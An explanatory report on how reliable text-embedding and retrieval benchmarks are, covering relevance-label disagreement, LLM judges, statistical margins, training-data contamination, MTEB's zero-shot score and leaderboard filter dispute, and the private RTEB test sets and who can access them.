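Such disagreements can change which system looks best. Fernandes and colleagues ranked 15 search systems by nDCG@10, first with the averaged labels and then with each auditor's labels alone. They compared each auditor's ranking with the averaged-label ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and falls as more pairs of systems change order. Two auditors' labels gave 0.94 and 0.92. The other two gave 0.54, so roughly a quarter of the pairs were reversed. Those two had skipped about 90 to 100 of the documents, so missing labels probably explain part of the difference.

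*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people do on MTEB tasks, using 16 datasets that cover reranking, classification, clustering and semantic textual similarity in English, Arabic, Russian, Norwegian and Danish. Three of its co-authors did the tasks without seeing the official labels, usually two per English task and one per task in another language. They averaged 77.6%. The best of 13 embedding models averaged 80.1%, and two other models also scored above the human average.

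HUME tests reranking instead of retrieval because a full corpus is too large for a person to read. It uses 20 to 49 queries per dataset. On the English reranking tasks, people scored 87.2 and the best model 96.4 on mean average precision, a measure that rewards placing relevant documents first. Part of this gap may arise because the annotators could only mark a document relevant or irrelevant, while a model's similarity scores also separate borderline documents from clear ones.

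The overall figures are hard to interpret because some of the datasets are faulty. El Assadi and colleagues describe three that they would replace:

- In a dataset that sorts short texts by emotion, many texts express several emotions or none clearly. People scored 45.8% and the best model 75.4%.
- In a dataset that groups scientific papers by field, many papers belong to more than one. The annotators' groupings agreed no better than chance.
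- In a Russian similarity dataset, the labels treat two texts as identical in meaning when one contains much more information. Some texts also include page numbers and advertisements left over from web pages.

El Assadi and colleagues argue that models beat people on such data by reproducing the labellers' habits. This is easier in classification, because MTEB trains a classifier on labelled examples from the dataset, while HUME's annotators had only instructions. The annotators agreed much better on reranking, so HUME's results are less worrying for search than for the overall MTEB average. The samples are small, though, and with about 48 texts, chance alone could move the 45.8% on emotions by 14 points either way.

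The retrieval datasets in BEIR have faults too. Weller and colleagues point out that SciFact, which tests retrieval of evidence about scientific claims, includes claims for which its creators didn't find enough evidence. FiQA uses the titles of forum posts as queries but leaves out the posts, so the question that somebody answered may be missing. NFCorpus labels a study of a high-fat meal as relevant to a query about treating asthma with fruit and vegetables, though the study doesn't discuss asthma. Weller and colleagues had a motive to look for faults, because their reranker, Rank1, did worse than older ones on BEIR, but readers can check these examples in the data.

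### Binary and graded labels

Graded labels let nDCG give more credit for a full answer than for a passing mention. To compute Recall@k and reciprocal rank, evaluators must first choose a cut-off that sorts the grades into relevant and not relevant. DL19 has grades from 0 to 3, and its official rule counts grades 2 and 3 as relevant, which gives 2,501 relevant passages. Counting grade 1 ("related") as well would give 4,102.

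The choice of how to count partly relevant documents can matter a lot for a single query. Suppose a model ranks a partly relevant document (grade 1) first and a fully relevant one (grade 2) second, and no other documents are relevant. Its nDCG@10 is 0.860 if the grades are used as gains, 1 if both documents count as relevant, and 0.631 if only the fully relevant one does.

Graded relevance labels are useful only if the lower grades mark passages that are at least partly relevant. DBpedia-Entity, another BEIR dataset, gives partial credit for a passage about architecture in 1989 when the query is "Eiffel Tower". Weller and colleagues eventually worked out that the connection was the tower's centenary that year, which the passage doesn't mention. Someone who wants evidence for a chatbot's answer would be better off counting such passages as irrelevant.

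### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that assigns relevance labels. It can label every document that the compared models return, which would remove the problem of unjudged documents if its labels are good enough.

LLM judges tend to label irrelevant documents as relevant. In the Brazilian test, the auditors unanimously called 360 pairs irrelevant, but GPT-5 mini labelled only about half of them irrelevant and DeepSeek-V3.2 about three quarters. Nelson and colleagues found that replacing human labels with GPT-4.1's raised nDCG@10 by an average of 51% on FiQA and 17% on Natural Questions. Some of this increase may be correct, since both datasets have few human labels and the judge will have found relevant documents that nobody had labelled. That can't explain the Brazilian result, because people had read the same documents.

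Generous labels don't necessarily change the order of the systems. Fernandes and colleagues used labels from three language models to rank systems by nDCG@10. Compared with the ranking from averaged human labels, these rankings had a τ of 0.81 to 0.92, higher than those from two of the four individual auditors. For Recall@10, τ was 0.77 to 0.85. Nelson and colleagues compared 11 systems on four datasets and found that human and GPT-4.1 labels agreed on the order of 78% to 91% of the pairs of systems, depending on the dataset. Most of the disagreements involved systems that the human labels couldn't reliably separate either, and only seven of the 220 pairs were clear reversals.

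They also describe the inflation as roughly uniform across systems, but on FiQA, Cohere's Embed v4 gained 29% and BM25 gained 74%. Some of this difference arises because the same absolute gain is a larger percentage of a lower score. The example still suggests caution about using an LLM judge to measure how far an embedding model is ahead of BM25.

A judge may also favour models from its own family. Meng and colleagues had rerankers judge one another, and each tended to give its highest scores to itself and to other sizes of the same model. The judges built from MonoT5 and RankLLaMA rated Rank1 much lower, in some cases close to BM25. Meng and colleagues did not test embedding models, but many of these now start from general language models, so it seems prudent to choose a judge from a different family than any model in the comparison.

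A second judge provides a further check. On TREC-COVID, 27% of the labels differed between GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but both sets of labels produced similar rankings and the same top system on nDCG@10.

El Assadi and colleagues report the least favourable result for LLM judges. On reranking, the best of nine language models scored 78.0, while people scored 88.3. Newer models have since overtaken all nine, so the gap may have shrunk. On this evidence, an LLM judge is good enough to separate models that are far apart on nDCG@10, but people should check a sample of its labels before relying on it to choose between models with close scores.

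### How much can the choice of queries matter?

Even with perfect labels, scores would have sampling error, because each is an average over a limited set of queries and another set of the same kind would give a different average. Evaluators usually estimate the uncertainty in a comparison with a paired bootstrap interval. For each of the $n$ queries, they subtract model B's score from model A's. A program then draws $n$ queries at random with replacement and averages their differences. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages is the 95% interval. If the interval includes zero, the test hasn't shown which model is better.

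When there are enough queries, a simple formula gives nearly the same margin on each side of the measured difference:

$$\text{margin}\approx 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of how much they vary from query to query. If $s_d$ is 0.25, the margins are:

| Number of queries | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| 43 (as in DL19) | 7.5 |
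| 50 (as in TREC-COVID) | 6.9 |
| 648 (as in FiQA) | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 2,401 | 1.0 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many queries. The 0.25 is only an illustration, and two versions of the same model would probably differ less. More queries also don't correct for missing labels, which consistently lower a model's score.

Comparing two models query by query gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because some queries are hard for every model. Suppose model A scores 62 and model B scores 60 on the same 1,000 queries. If each model's per-query scores have a standard deviation of 35 points and the two sets have a correlation of 0.75, the differences have a standard deviation of about 25 points. Each model's score then has a margin of error of 2.2 points, so the two intervals overlap, but the margin on the difference is only 1.5 points, which puts A's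 lead between 0.5 and 3.5 points. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) warns against treating overlapping intervals as evidence of no difference, and *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) uses a paired test for its closest comparisons for the same reason.

The more models evaluators compare, the more likely some will look different by chance. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still look different at the 95% level. Evaluators can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each pair.

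### What is a one-point lead worth?

Suppose the top models on a retrieval leaderboard are one point apart. On a single dataset of 1,000 queries, that lead is within the margin of 1.5 points. Averaging over ten such datasets with the same $s_d$ reduces the margin to 0.5. But if one of the ten has only 50 queries, as TREC-COVID does, the margin rises to 0.8, because that dataset is far noisier but has the same weight as the others. A one-point lead would then barely count as real for these ten datasets.

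Those margins don't account for the choice of datasets, which could also have changed the result. For example, Weller and colleagues ran rerankers on nine BEIR datasets, where MonoT5-3B averaged 44.7 and RankLLaMA-13B averaged 44.6. MonoT5's largest lead on a single dataset was 9.7 points (NFCorpus), and RankLLaMA's was 8.5 (Touché-2020). RankLLaMA would lead the average by 1.1 points if NFCorpus were left out, and MonoT5 would lead by about as much if Touché-2020 were left out instead.

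Treating the nine datasets as a random sample gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 points on the average difference. This figure is rough because benchmark datasets aren't chosen at random, but it is closer to what a buyer needs to know, since a company's own documents are in effect one more dataset. A one-point lead on a leaderboard is weak evidence of which model will do better on those documents.

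Scores also vary with the wording of the query instruction. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six small open-weight models with about 40 reasonable instructions for each of 11 tasks. The standard deviation across instructions was typically 2% to 6% of the score, or 1.2 to 3.6 points on a score of 60. MTEB scores each model with one instruction per task, and the model's developer can choose it. When bge-large used its best instruction and the other models used the default, it rose from fifth place to third.

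The leader's score is also likely to be too high. A model usually comes first through both quality and luck, and the luck would not carry over to new queries. If ten equally good models were tested on 1,000 queries with an $s_d$ of 0.25, the winner's score would on average be about 0.9 points above its true level. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect on 14 language-model benchmarks, none of them for embeddings, and found that the top score was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. This bias comes from sampling error, so keeping the test data private doesn't prevent it.

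Xu and colleagues recommend publishing the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold and grouping models whose ranges overlap. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place, but this method placed 13 in the leading group.

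## How much can training on similar data raise a benchmark score?

A leaderboard score is not a reliable sign of how a model will do on new text if its developers trained it on the benchmark's data or on very similar data. In the closest thing to a controlled test, training on such data raised one model's MTEB average by 6.6 points and its retrieval average by 2.1, while its scores on a separate retrieval benchmark fell slightly.

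Contamination, the overlap between training and test data, covers several practices that developers regard very differently. Many dataset creators divide their data into a training split and a test split, which is used for scoring.

| Practice | Example | How developers regard it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items in the training data | A web crawl picks up a test query and its answer | A fault, usually accidental |
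| Training on a test dataset's training split | Training on one part of FEVER and reporting a score on the other | Widely accepted, but disputed when the score serves as evidence about new text |
| Synthetic data that resembles the benchmark | A language model writes queries about the documents in a test corpus | Synthetic data in general is accepted; undisclosed imitation of a benchmark is not |
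| Choosing between model versions by benchmark score | Releasing whichever of twenty versions has the best BEIR average | Common and seldom discussed |

### Test items in the training data

Accidental overlap between training and test queries is easy to find. In *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022) searched MS MARCO and a log of 10 million other web queries and found near-duplicates of 172 of the 250 test queries in Robust04, a TREC collection of mostly news articles. They also cite earlier work that found similar or duplicate training queries for 79% of the queries in DL19.

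A near-duplicate query doesn't necessarily help, because the training data pairs it with a different document. Fröbe and colleagues therefore trained five rerankers without any overlap, with near-duplicates, and with Robust04's own queries and labels. Their nDCG@10 scores, multiplied by 100, were:

| Reranker | No overlap | Near-duplicate queries | Test queries and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| monoT5 | 46.1 | 45.7 | 47.8 |
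| monoBERT | 39.4 | 37.3 | 39.6 |
| PACRR | 38.2 | 36.4 | 39.1 |
| Duet | 20.1 | 19.8 | 22.4 |
| KNRM | 19.4 | 21.4 | 30.9 |

Training on near-duplicates lowered four of the five scores, though it moved KNRM ahead of Duet. Training on the test labels raised every score, by 11.5 points for KNRM but only 1.7 for monoT5, the strongest model. In further tests with monoT5, the benefit shrank as the leaked examples became a smaller share of the training data. These rerankers trained on at most 128,000 examples, whereas embedding models often train on hundreds of millions of pairs. No one has measured the size of the effect on a current embedding model.

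Developers usually search for overlap by comparing strings of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, reports a scan against 208 benchmarks that removed 88,625 documents. Such a scan misses paraphrased or translated test items. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) cites a language model with 13 billion parameters that reached GPT-4's level on benchmarks after training on reworded test items.

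Sourty, Chaffin and colleagues (2026), in *DenseOn with the LateOn*, removed from BEIR any text that overlapped with their training data. They looked for exact copies and for texts that shared at least half of their 13-word sequences. This removed 1.5% of ArguAna and 88.6% of Natural Questions, and left so little of CQADupStack, a forum dataset, that they dropped it. They then compared the rankings of 13 models on the full and reduced versions of BEIR.

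Five of the 13 models use late interaction, meaning they store a vector for every token instead of one for the whole text. All five held or improved their rank, and one rose from eleventh to fifth. Six of the eight ordinary embedding models fell. Sourty and colleagues conclude that late-interaction models generalise better beyond their training data. That may be right, but removing most of the Natural Questions corpus also made that test much easier, and pplx-embed-v1-0.6b's score rose from 62.0 to 91.6. Overlap was also measured against Sourty and colleagues' data, which may differ a lot from what the other developers used.

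The order of the ordinary embedding models changed little. One model, harrier-oss-v1-0.6b, passed three others, and two more that were 0.02 points apart swapped places.

GTE-ModernBERT and modernbert-embed-base start from the same network but were trained on different data. GTE-ModernBERT led by 2.3 points on the full BEIR and by 1.0 on the reduced version. Sourty and colleagues had rebuilt a training mixture that GTE's developers described but did not release, so the text they removed from BEIR probably overlaps with GTE-ModernBERT's training data too. That overlap could explain part of its lead on the full BEIR, but the lead may also have shrunk because the reduced version omits CQADupStack and has smaller corpora.

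### Training on the benchmark's training splits

Dataset creators publish training splits for others to train on, and researchers routinely do so. *Causal2Vec* (2025) uses a shared public collection of about 1.5 million training examples, which it describes as mainstream practice, and compares its results only with those of models trained on public retrieval data. This comparison is fair within that group because all the models have had similar help from their training data.

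BEIR, however, was supposed to test models on unfamiliar text. *Teaching Dense Retrieval Models to Specialize with Listwise Distillation* (2025) reports that the GTE and Arctic models include FEVER and other BEIR datasets in their training data, and suggests that developers may do this to stay competitive. Sourty and colleagues themselves train on five BEIR datasets. Models trained without BEIR data then look worse than their rivals. IBM did not train its Granite models on MS MARCO because of the dataset's licence, so *Granite Embedding Models* (2025) also reports a retrieval average without MS MARCO.

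Li, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Making Text Embedders Few-Shot Learners*, provide the closest thing to a controlled measurement. They trained their model, bge-en-icl, on two sets of data. The smaller set was a public collection that other researchers also use. The larger one added many datasets that appear in MTEB. The table gives the results on the original English benchmark, along with the number of its datasets that each training set overlaps with, counted from their lists:

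| Type of task (datasets) | Overlap, smaller set | Overlap, larger set | Score, smaller set | Score, larger set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (15) | 5 | 7 | 59.59 | 61.67 | +2.08 |
| Reranking (4) | 0 | 2 | 56.85 | 59.66 | +2.81 |
| Clustering (11) | 0 | 11 | 42.61 | 57.51 | +14.90 |
| Classification (12) | 0 | 8 | 75.47 | 88.62 | +13.15 |
| Semantic textual similarity (10) | 0 | 3 | 83.30 | 83.74 | +0.44 |
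| Pair classification (3) | 0 | 0 | 87.87 | 86.93 | −0.94 |
| Summarisation (1) | 0 | 0 | 29.52 | 30.75 | +1.23 |
| **All (56)** | **5** | **31** | **64.67** | **71.24** | **+6.57** |

Nearly nine tenths of the overall gain came from clustering and classification, where the larger set covered most or all of the test datasets. bge-en-icl had the highest average of the twelve leading models in Li and colleagues' table with that set, but would have come last with the smaller one. On retrieval alone, switching to the larger set would have moved it from fifth to first.

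The gain did not carry over to AIR-Bench, a retrieval benchmark with test data generated by language models. Training on the larger set lowered the average there from 53.60 to 52.93 on question answering and from 74.86 to 73.75 on long documents. Li and colleagues suspect that the model overfit, adapting to the MTEB datasets at the expense of others. Drops this small could also be noise, but there's no sign that the two extra points on MTEB retrieval made the model better at retrieval in general.

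The smaller set already contained data from five of the 15 retrieval datasets, so the 2.08-point gain reflects the addition of only two more, ArguAna and FiQA. If the whole gain came from those two, they rose by about 16 points on average. The larger set also left out four datasets, most of them multilingual or Chinese, which may have affected the score too.

In *Gecko*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on a Google model. They trained one version only on synthetic data and another on the same data plus human-labelled datasets, including Natural Questions, HotpotQA, FEVER and several classification datasets. The human-labelled data raised the MTEB average from 62.64 to 66.31 and the retrieval average from 53.16 to 55.70. Classification rose by 10.9 points, but clustering rose by only 0.7, and the listed additions included no clustering datasets. Clustering rose by 14.9 points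 for bge-en-icl, and the contrast suggests that this gain came from training on the test datasets themselves. Lee and colleagues also added medical questions and other data from outside MTEB, so some of Gecko's 2.5-point retrieval gain may not come from overlap.

In code search, *CodeXEmbed* (2024) likewise reports that further training on data from CoIR, a code-retrieval benchmark, raised the scores of every size of its model. No one has measured how many points a current model would lose on BEIR if its developers left out all of BEIR's training splits and changed nothing else.

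### The zero-shot score

MTEB's maintainers responded by asking developers to declare their training datasets. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, define the zero-shot score as

$$z=1-\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

where $n_{\text{train}}$ is the number of a benchmark's datasets that the model trained on and $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of datasets in the benchmark. The English v2 benchmark has 41 datasets, so a model that trained on two of them scores 1 − 2/41, or 95%. This is the score of e5-mistral-7b-instruct, whose training data includes HotpotQA and FEVER.

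Both of those are retrieval datasets, so over the benchmark's ten retrieval tasks alone, e5-mistral's zero-shot score would be 80%. Climate-FEVER counts as unseen even though it was built on the same Wikipedia corpus as FEVER. English v2, which Enevoldsen and colleagues describe as a zero-shot benchmark, is zero-shot only for models whose developers avoided its datasets.

The formula also counts datasets instead of examples. Training on a hundred examples from FEVER lowers the score as much as training on all of them, and training on the test split lowers it no more than training on the training split. The score depends on what developers disclose, and they may not know everything their models were trained on. Many embedding models start from a general language model, whose web-scale training data can include pages that quote test items. The formula also doesn't cover synthetic data, so a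 model trained on close imitations of every test query could get a score of 100% from it.

Chung and colleagues plot models' mean scores on the original English benchmark against their zero-shot scores, and report that the highest-ranking models reached their positions by training on benchmark tasks. The plot shows that high scores and training on benchmark tasks go together, but not how much of a high score comes from that training, because the same developers may also use larger networks, more data and better methods. The plot also leaves out models with undisclosed training data, because they have no zero-shot score.

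Li and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about cause because it kept the base network and method the same. By the overlap counts above, bge-en-icl's zero-shot score fell from 91% to 45% while its mean score rose by 6.6 points. But the experiment covers only one model, and most of the rise came from tasks other than retrieval.

### The dispute over the leaderboard's filter

*Zero shot* (x-tabdeveloping, 2025), a change to the leaderboard's code, added a zero-shot filter in January 2025. By default, the filter hid models with any declared overlap with the benchmark and kept those with unknown training data, marked with a warning sign.

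A contributor, orionw, wanted to hide models with undisclosed training data too, arguing that showing them "continues to incentivize keeping data hidden" and that the leaderboard had enough influence to change how companies behave. Kenneth Enevoldsen, one of the maintainers, feared that a strict default would leave many tables nearly empty and send visitors to the unfiltered list or to another leaderboard. He wrote that he would happily recommend OpenAI's or Cohere's models to a friend despite their undisclosed data, but probably not a model tuned on the benchmark's training sets.

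Luke Merrick, who worked on the Arctic Embed models, supported the aim of the filter. He was frustrated that top-ranked models had trained on the training sets of nearly half the benchmark's datasets, because nobody could tell whether they were better or merely overfitted. His team had seen signs of overfitting on MIRACL, a multilingual Wikipedia benchmark. According to *Arctic-Embed 2.0* (2024), many developers, including Arctic's own, train on MIRACL's training data. Merrick reported that some competing models did much worse on CLEF, an older news collection without a training set. CLEF also differs in subject, so the drop may not be due to overfitting alone. He thought keeping test data private would be the most reliable remedy.

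If two companies trained equally good models on FEVER and only one said so, the default filter would hide that company's model and display the other. Even e5-mistral, at 95%, would have been hidden. Users complained that this penalised transparency, and Chung and colleagues agree that the filter was too restrictive. The maintainers replaced it with a more graduated approach that keeps such models visible and gives users information about overlap. According to Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard*, a later rebuild of the site still lets users check whether a model was trained on benchmark data.

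Both sides had a reasonable case. A strict filter would have removed the advantage of not disclosing training data, but it would also have excluded models that many buyers want to compare. The graduated approach keeps those models and no longer hides the ones whose developers honestly disclose overlap. However, a company that discloses overlap still gets a visibly lower zero-shot score, while a company that discloses nothing gets no score at all.

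### Synthetic training data

Developers now train most leading embedding models partly on text written by language models. This practice began in earnest with e5-mistral, which scored 64.6 on MTEB with public data alone and 66.6 with synthetic examples added. In Li and colleagues' table, e5-mistral's retrieval average rose from 52.78 to 56.90, a larger gain than either bge-en-icl or Gecko got from additional labelled data.

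Such a gain could mean that the model had improved in general or that the synthetic data happened to suit the tests. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) examined this by recreating e5-mistral's synthetic data with open language models. Adding the recreated data to public data raised the average MTEB score of each of three base models, including gains of 2.4 points for one version of Mistral and 5.1 points for the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B.

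The researchers then trained models on all 16 combinations of four kinds of synthetic data, which differed in query and document length. For each kind, they compared the eight models trained on it with the eight that weren't. Long queries paired with short documents, a format that suits classification, raised classification scores by 6.65 points. Short queries paired with long documents, as in ordinary search, raised reranking scores by 0.27 points and lowered semantic textual similarity scores by 1.34. Most individual MTEB tasks showed no statistically significant improvement. Even the kind of data that raised the overall clustering score clearly improved only two clustering datasets, one drawn from StackExchange and one from arXiv. The gains look limited to particular tasks and datasets, so a buyer can't assume that a higher average from synthetic data will mean better results on another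 task.

Synthetic training data can resemble a benchmark closely or only loosely. For Gecko, a language model read web passages and wrote a search task and a matching query for each. Some of the tasks, such as finding a passage that shows whether a claim is true, resemble tasks in BEIR, but the passages came from the open web. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025) stays much closer to the benchmark and trains models on synthetic queries for BEIR's own corpora. It does so openly, to study how to adapt a model to a known collection. This research is useful because a company can do the same with its own documents, but the resulting scores don't predict how the model would do on a corpus for which nobody had generated queries.

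This kind of imitation is hard to detect from outside. *Causal2Vec* notes that many industry models, including Qwen3 Embedding, rely on large amounts of synthetic data that their developers haven't published. Even if they published it, the imitation might go unnoticed, because a word-overlap check can miss rewritten test items entirely, as *SHELF* (2026) points out. A new test set built to match an old one avoids this problem. *SHELF* cites such a test for school mathematics, on which some language models scored up to eight points lower than on the original. No one has measured the corresponding drop for embedding models, or how many leaderboard points any of them gained from synthetic imitation of the test data.

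### Choosing versions by benchmark score

A developer can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on any of it. Sourty and colleagues searched over filtering thresholds and mixtures of training data, and scored each candidate recipe on the full BEIR suite. They also compared two scoring formulas for their late-interaction model and chose the one with the higher BEIR average (56.46 against 56.19). They then reported BEIR results for the finished models. They differ from other developers mainly in describing this process so openly.

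Part of the resulting gain is luck, as with the top score on a leaderboard. If the average scores of equally good versions vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, which is plausible for ten datasets of 1,000 queries each, the best of twenty will score about 0.4 points too high on average, and the best of a hundred about 0.5. This is small compared with the gains from training on the benchmark's datasets, but enough to change the order of models with close scores.

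The rest of the gain is harder to estimate. A search over recipes also favours those that suit BEIR's particular mix of Wikipedia passages, scientific abstracts and forum posts, and some of that advantage would disappear on other documents. Removing overlapping text from the test afterwards, as Sourty and colleagues did, doesn't correct for this. A developer could measure the effect by choosing recipes on one group of datasets and reporting scores on another, but nobody has measured it for the models on the leaderboard. During the filter dispute, orionw suggested that companies certify that they had neither trained nor validated their models on MTEB, whereas the zero-shot score covers only training.

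## Do private test sets give a fairer ranking?

Luke Merrick recommended secret test data during the dispute over the filter. Developers can't train on queries they have never seen, or release whichever version scores best on them. But a private test is fair only if no competitor knows more about it than the others, and outsiders have to take that on trust. The main private test of embedding models, RTEB, launched in October 2025. In 2026 MTEB stopped counting RTEB's private results in the ranking.

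### RTEB's open and private halves

*Introducing RTEB* (Liu, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrieval benchmark scored by nDCG@10, with tasks mostly from law, finance, healthcare and programming. It lists 20 open datasets, which anyone can download in full, and 13 private ones, which only MTEB's maintainers are supposed to have access to. Developers can ask the maintainers to run a private test by opening an issue on the project's GitHub page. For each private dataset, the maintainers publish a description, some statistics and a few sample queries with documents and labels.

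Outside researchers can run only the open half of the benchmark themselves. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings*, for example, reports results on 16 open datasets and none on the private ones.

Liu and colleagues count 20 languages, including Bengali and Finnish, but the private half covers far fewer. One open dataset, a reduced version of MIRACL, accounts for 18 languages. The descriptions of the private datasets mention only English, German, French and Japanese, apart from programming languages, so the private scores don't help someone choose a model for Finnish.

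Some of the datasets are also small. Two of the open legal ones have only 50 queries each, too few to distinguish models whose scores differ by only a few points.

### What does a gap between the halves mean?

Liu and colleagues argue that a significant drop in scores from the open datasets to the private ones suggests overfitting, and they report that some models already show such a drop. But the open and private datasets differ too much in difficulty for this reasoning to work.

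In January 2026 Octen, a developer whose model then led the leaderboard, published a table of 18 models' scores on the public and private halves. All 18 scored higher on the private half, by an average of 10.4 points. In *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, Stephan Tulkens reports the same pattern for four static models, which give a word the same vector whatever its context. They scored 13 to 19 points higher on the private half. One of them scored 23.23 on the public half and 36.63 on the private half.

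The dataset descriptions suggest that this is because some of the private tasks are easier. In several private datasets, the query is the title or a summary of the document that the model has to find. One of the open legal datasets has a much harder task, in which the model gets a description of a legal situation and has to find relevant precedents among about 3,000 cases from India's Supreme Court.

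The gap for a model $m$ therefore has several parts:

$$\text{private}_m-\text{open}_m=D+F_m+P_m-O_m$$

Here $D$ is how much easier the private half is for a typical model, and $F_m$ is how much better model $m$ suits the private half's languages and subjects than other models do. $O_m$ and $P_m$ are the points the model gained by fitting the open and the private data. Liu and colleagues want to detect $O_m$, but they can calculate only the total from the scores. If $D$ is 10 and a model gained 6 points by overfitting to the open datasets, it will still score 4 points higher on the private ones, so the overfitting won't appear as a drop.

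Comparing a model's gap with the average gap removes most of $D$. These are ten of the 18 models, with scores multiplied by 100 and ranks among the 18:

| Model | Open | Private | Gap | Rank, open | Rank, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 79.53 | 81.57 | 2.04 | 1 | 2 |
| Octen-Embedding-4B | 77.47 | 79.42 | 1.95 | 2 | 6 |
| voyage-3-large | 74.34 | 82.77 | 8.43 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 73.10 | 78.38 | 5.28 | 5 | 8 |
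| gemini-embedding-001 | 72.18 | 80.75 | 8.57 | 6 | 4 |
| voyage-3.5 | 71.39 | 81.02 | 9.63 | 7 | 3 |
| Cohere Embed v4 | 65.34 | 79.43 | 14.09 | 9 | 5 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 61.10 | 71.30 | 10.20 | 11 | 11 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 58.05 | 66.91 | 8.86 | 12 | 17 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 50.90 | 70.91 | 20.01 | 18 | 12 |

Octen presents its similar scores on the two halves as proof that its models don't overfit. But its gap is only 2, compared with an average of 10.4, and overfitting to the open half would shrink the gap by raising scores there. The small gap is therefore, if anything, weak evidence of overfitting. It is weak because the gap also tends to narrow near the top of the table, where models have less room to improve on the easier half.

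Language could also explain an unusual gap. Seven of the 13 private datasets are in German, French or Japanese, but only four of the 20 open ones include any of these languages. A commenter on the launch post noticed that English-only models tended to do worse on the private datasets. Such a model could do worse on them without having overfitted. Comparing models on RTEB's English subset would mostly avoid this problem.

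The private half is more informative for comparing two versions of the same model, because the difference in difficulty between the halves affects both versions alike. Octen built its models by further training Qwen3 models on synthetic data designed to cover RTEB's four subject areas and all its languages. Its 8B model presumably started from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, since Octen lists the 4B version as the starting point for its own 4B model. Octen's 8B model beats Qwen3-Embedding-8B by 6.4 points on the open half and by 3.2 on the private half. The private gain is smaller partly because there was less room for improvement, but the extra training also closed only 15% of the remaining distance to a perfect score there, compared with 24% on the open half. So the training seems to have helped with data that Octen hadn't seen, but by about half as much as the open scores suggest.

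### How secret is the private data?

Eight of the 13 private datasets have descriptions that point to public material:

| Private dataset | Published description |
|---|---|
| Japanese law | 8,750 records from the government's e-Gov website; titles are the queries |
| French law | Tax cases of the Conseil d'État from an open repository; titles are the queries |
| English finance 1 | TAT-QA, a question-answering dataset about tables and text |
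| English finance 4 | FiQA, Stanford's Alpaca and 1,300 pairs written with GPT-3.5 |
| Code | Functions from GitHub; their documentation comments are the queries |
| Japanese code | Part of the CoNaLa challenge, with Japanese questions |
| German dialogues | Several public collections; summaries are the queries |
| French trivia | 4,118 question-answer pairs with passages from Wikipedia |

The maintainers keep secret how they selected and processed this material, but developers may well have trained on the material itself. Models trained on FiQA, such as bge-en-icl, have probably seen some of the pairs in the fourth finance dataset. Pairing the titles of Japanese laws with their texts is also a sensible way to make training data for legal search, so a developer could recreate much of a private test without knowing it.

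The open half is even more exposed because it includes HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that language-model developers have used for years. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some recent language models can reproduce HumanEval problems with their answers. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, answered a problem and then continued with the next ones in order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of the problems under a strict test that requires the complete question and answer to match. Nobody has measured how much this memorization helps an embedding model built on one of these language models.

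Keeping a test set private also stops outsiders from checking its labels. The labels in the private German law dataset come partly from citations and partly from BM25 similarity, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the BM25 part biases the data. This bias would presumably favour models that rank documents somewhat as BM25 does. Sceptics could relabel the top results in an open dataset, as Weller and colleagues did for DL19, but only people with access could do this for the German dataset.

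### Who has access?

Liu and colleagues write that all maintainers commit not to publish models trained on the private datasets, and to test on those datasets only through public channels. But at least one person behind the benchmark has ties to Voyage AI, which sells embedding models that RTEB ranks. *Introducing RTEB* lists Frank Liu as its first author, and his Hugging Face profile lists two organisations, the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark and Voyage AI.

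This is a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that anyone misused the data. People who know how to test search models often work for companies that make them, and a benchmark that excluded them all would lose much of its expertise. The project also had safeguards:

- Liu proposed adding RTEB's code to MTEB in April 2025 (*[WIP] Add RTEB retrieval code*). Kenneth Enevoldsen and another MTEB member objected to duplicate datasets and models, and Enevoldsen asked him to keep MTEB's format for results. RTEB now runs on MTEB's shared code, which anyone can read.
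- The maintainers run the private tests. Tulkens notes that Enevoldsen ran all four of his models.
- *mteb 2.27.22* (Enevoldsen, Tazi and Reimers, 2026), a release of the software from late November, names Enevoldsen, Roman Solomatin and Isaac Chung as maintainers. Liu is not among them.

The pledge covers only training on the data, so someone who has read the test queries could still make better guesses about what other training data to collect. The published descriptions reduce this advantage, since every developer can learn from them that the test includes French tax cases.

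Octen complained in issue 3902 on MTEB's GitHub page that some participants could see the private datasets while others could not. It argued that this could give those with access an unfair advantage even if they didn't intend to cheat. As evidence, it pointed to models whose lead came mainly from the private half. Octen also says that core members of MTEB acknowledged the structural problem. Its account is not neutral, because Octen was itself a competitor, ranking first on the open half and second on the private half.

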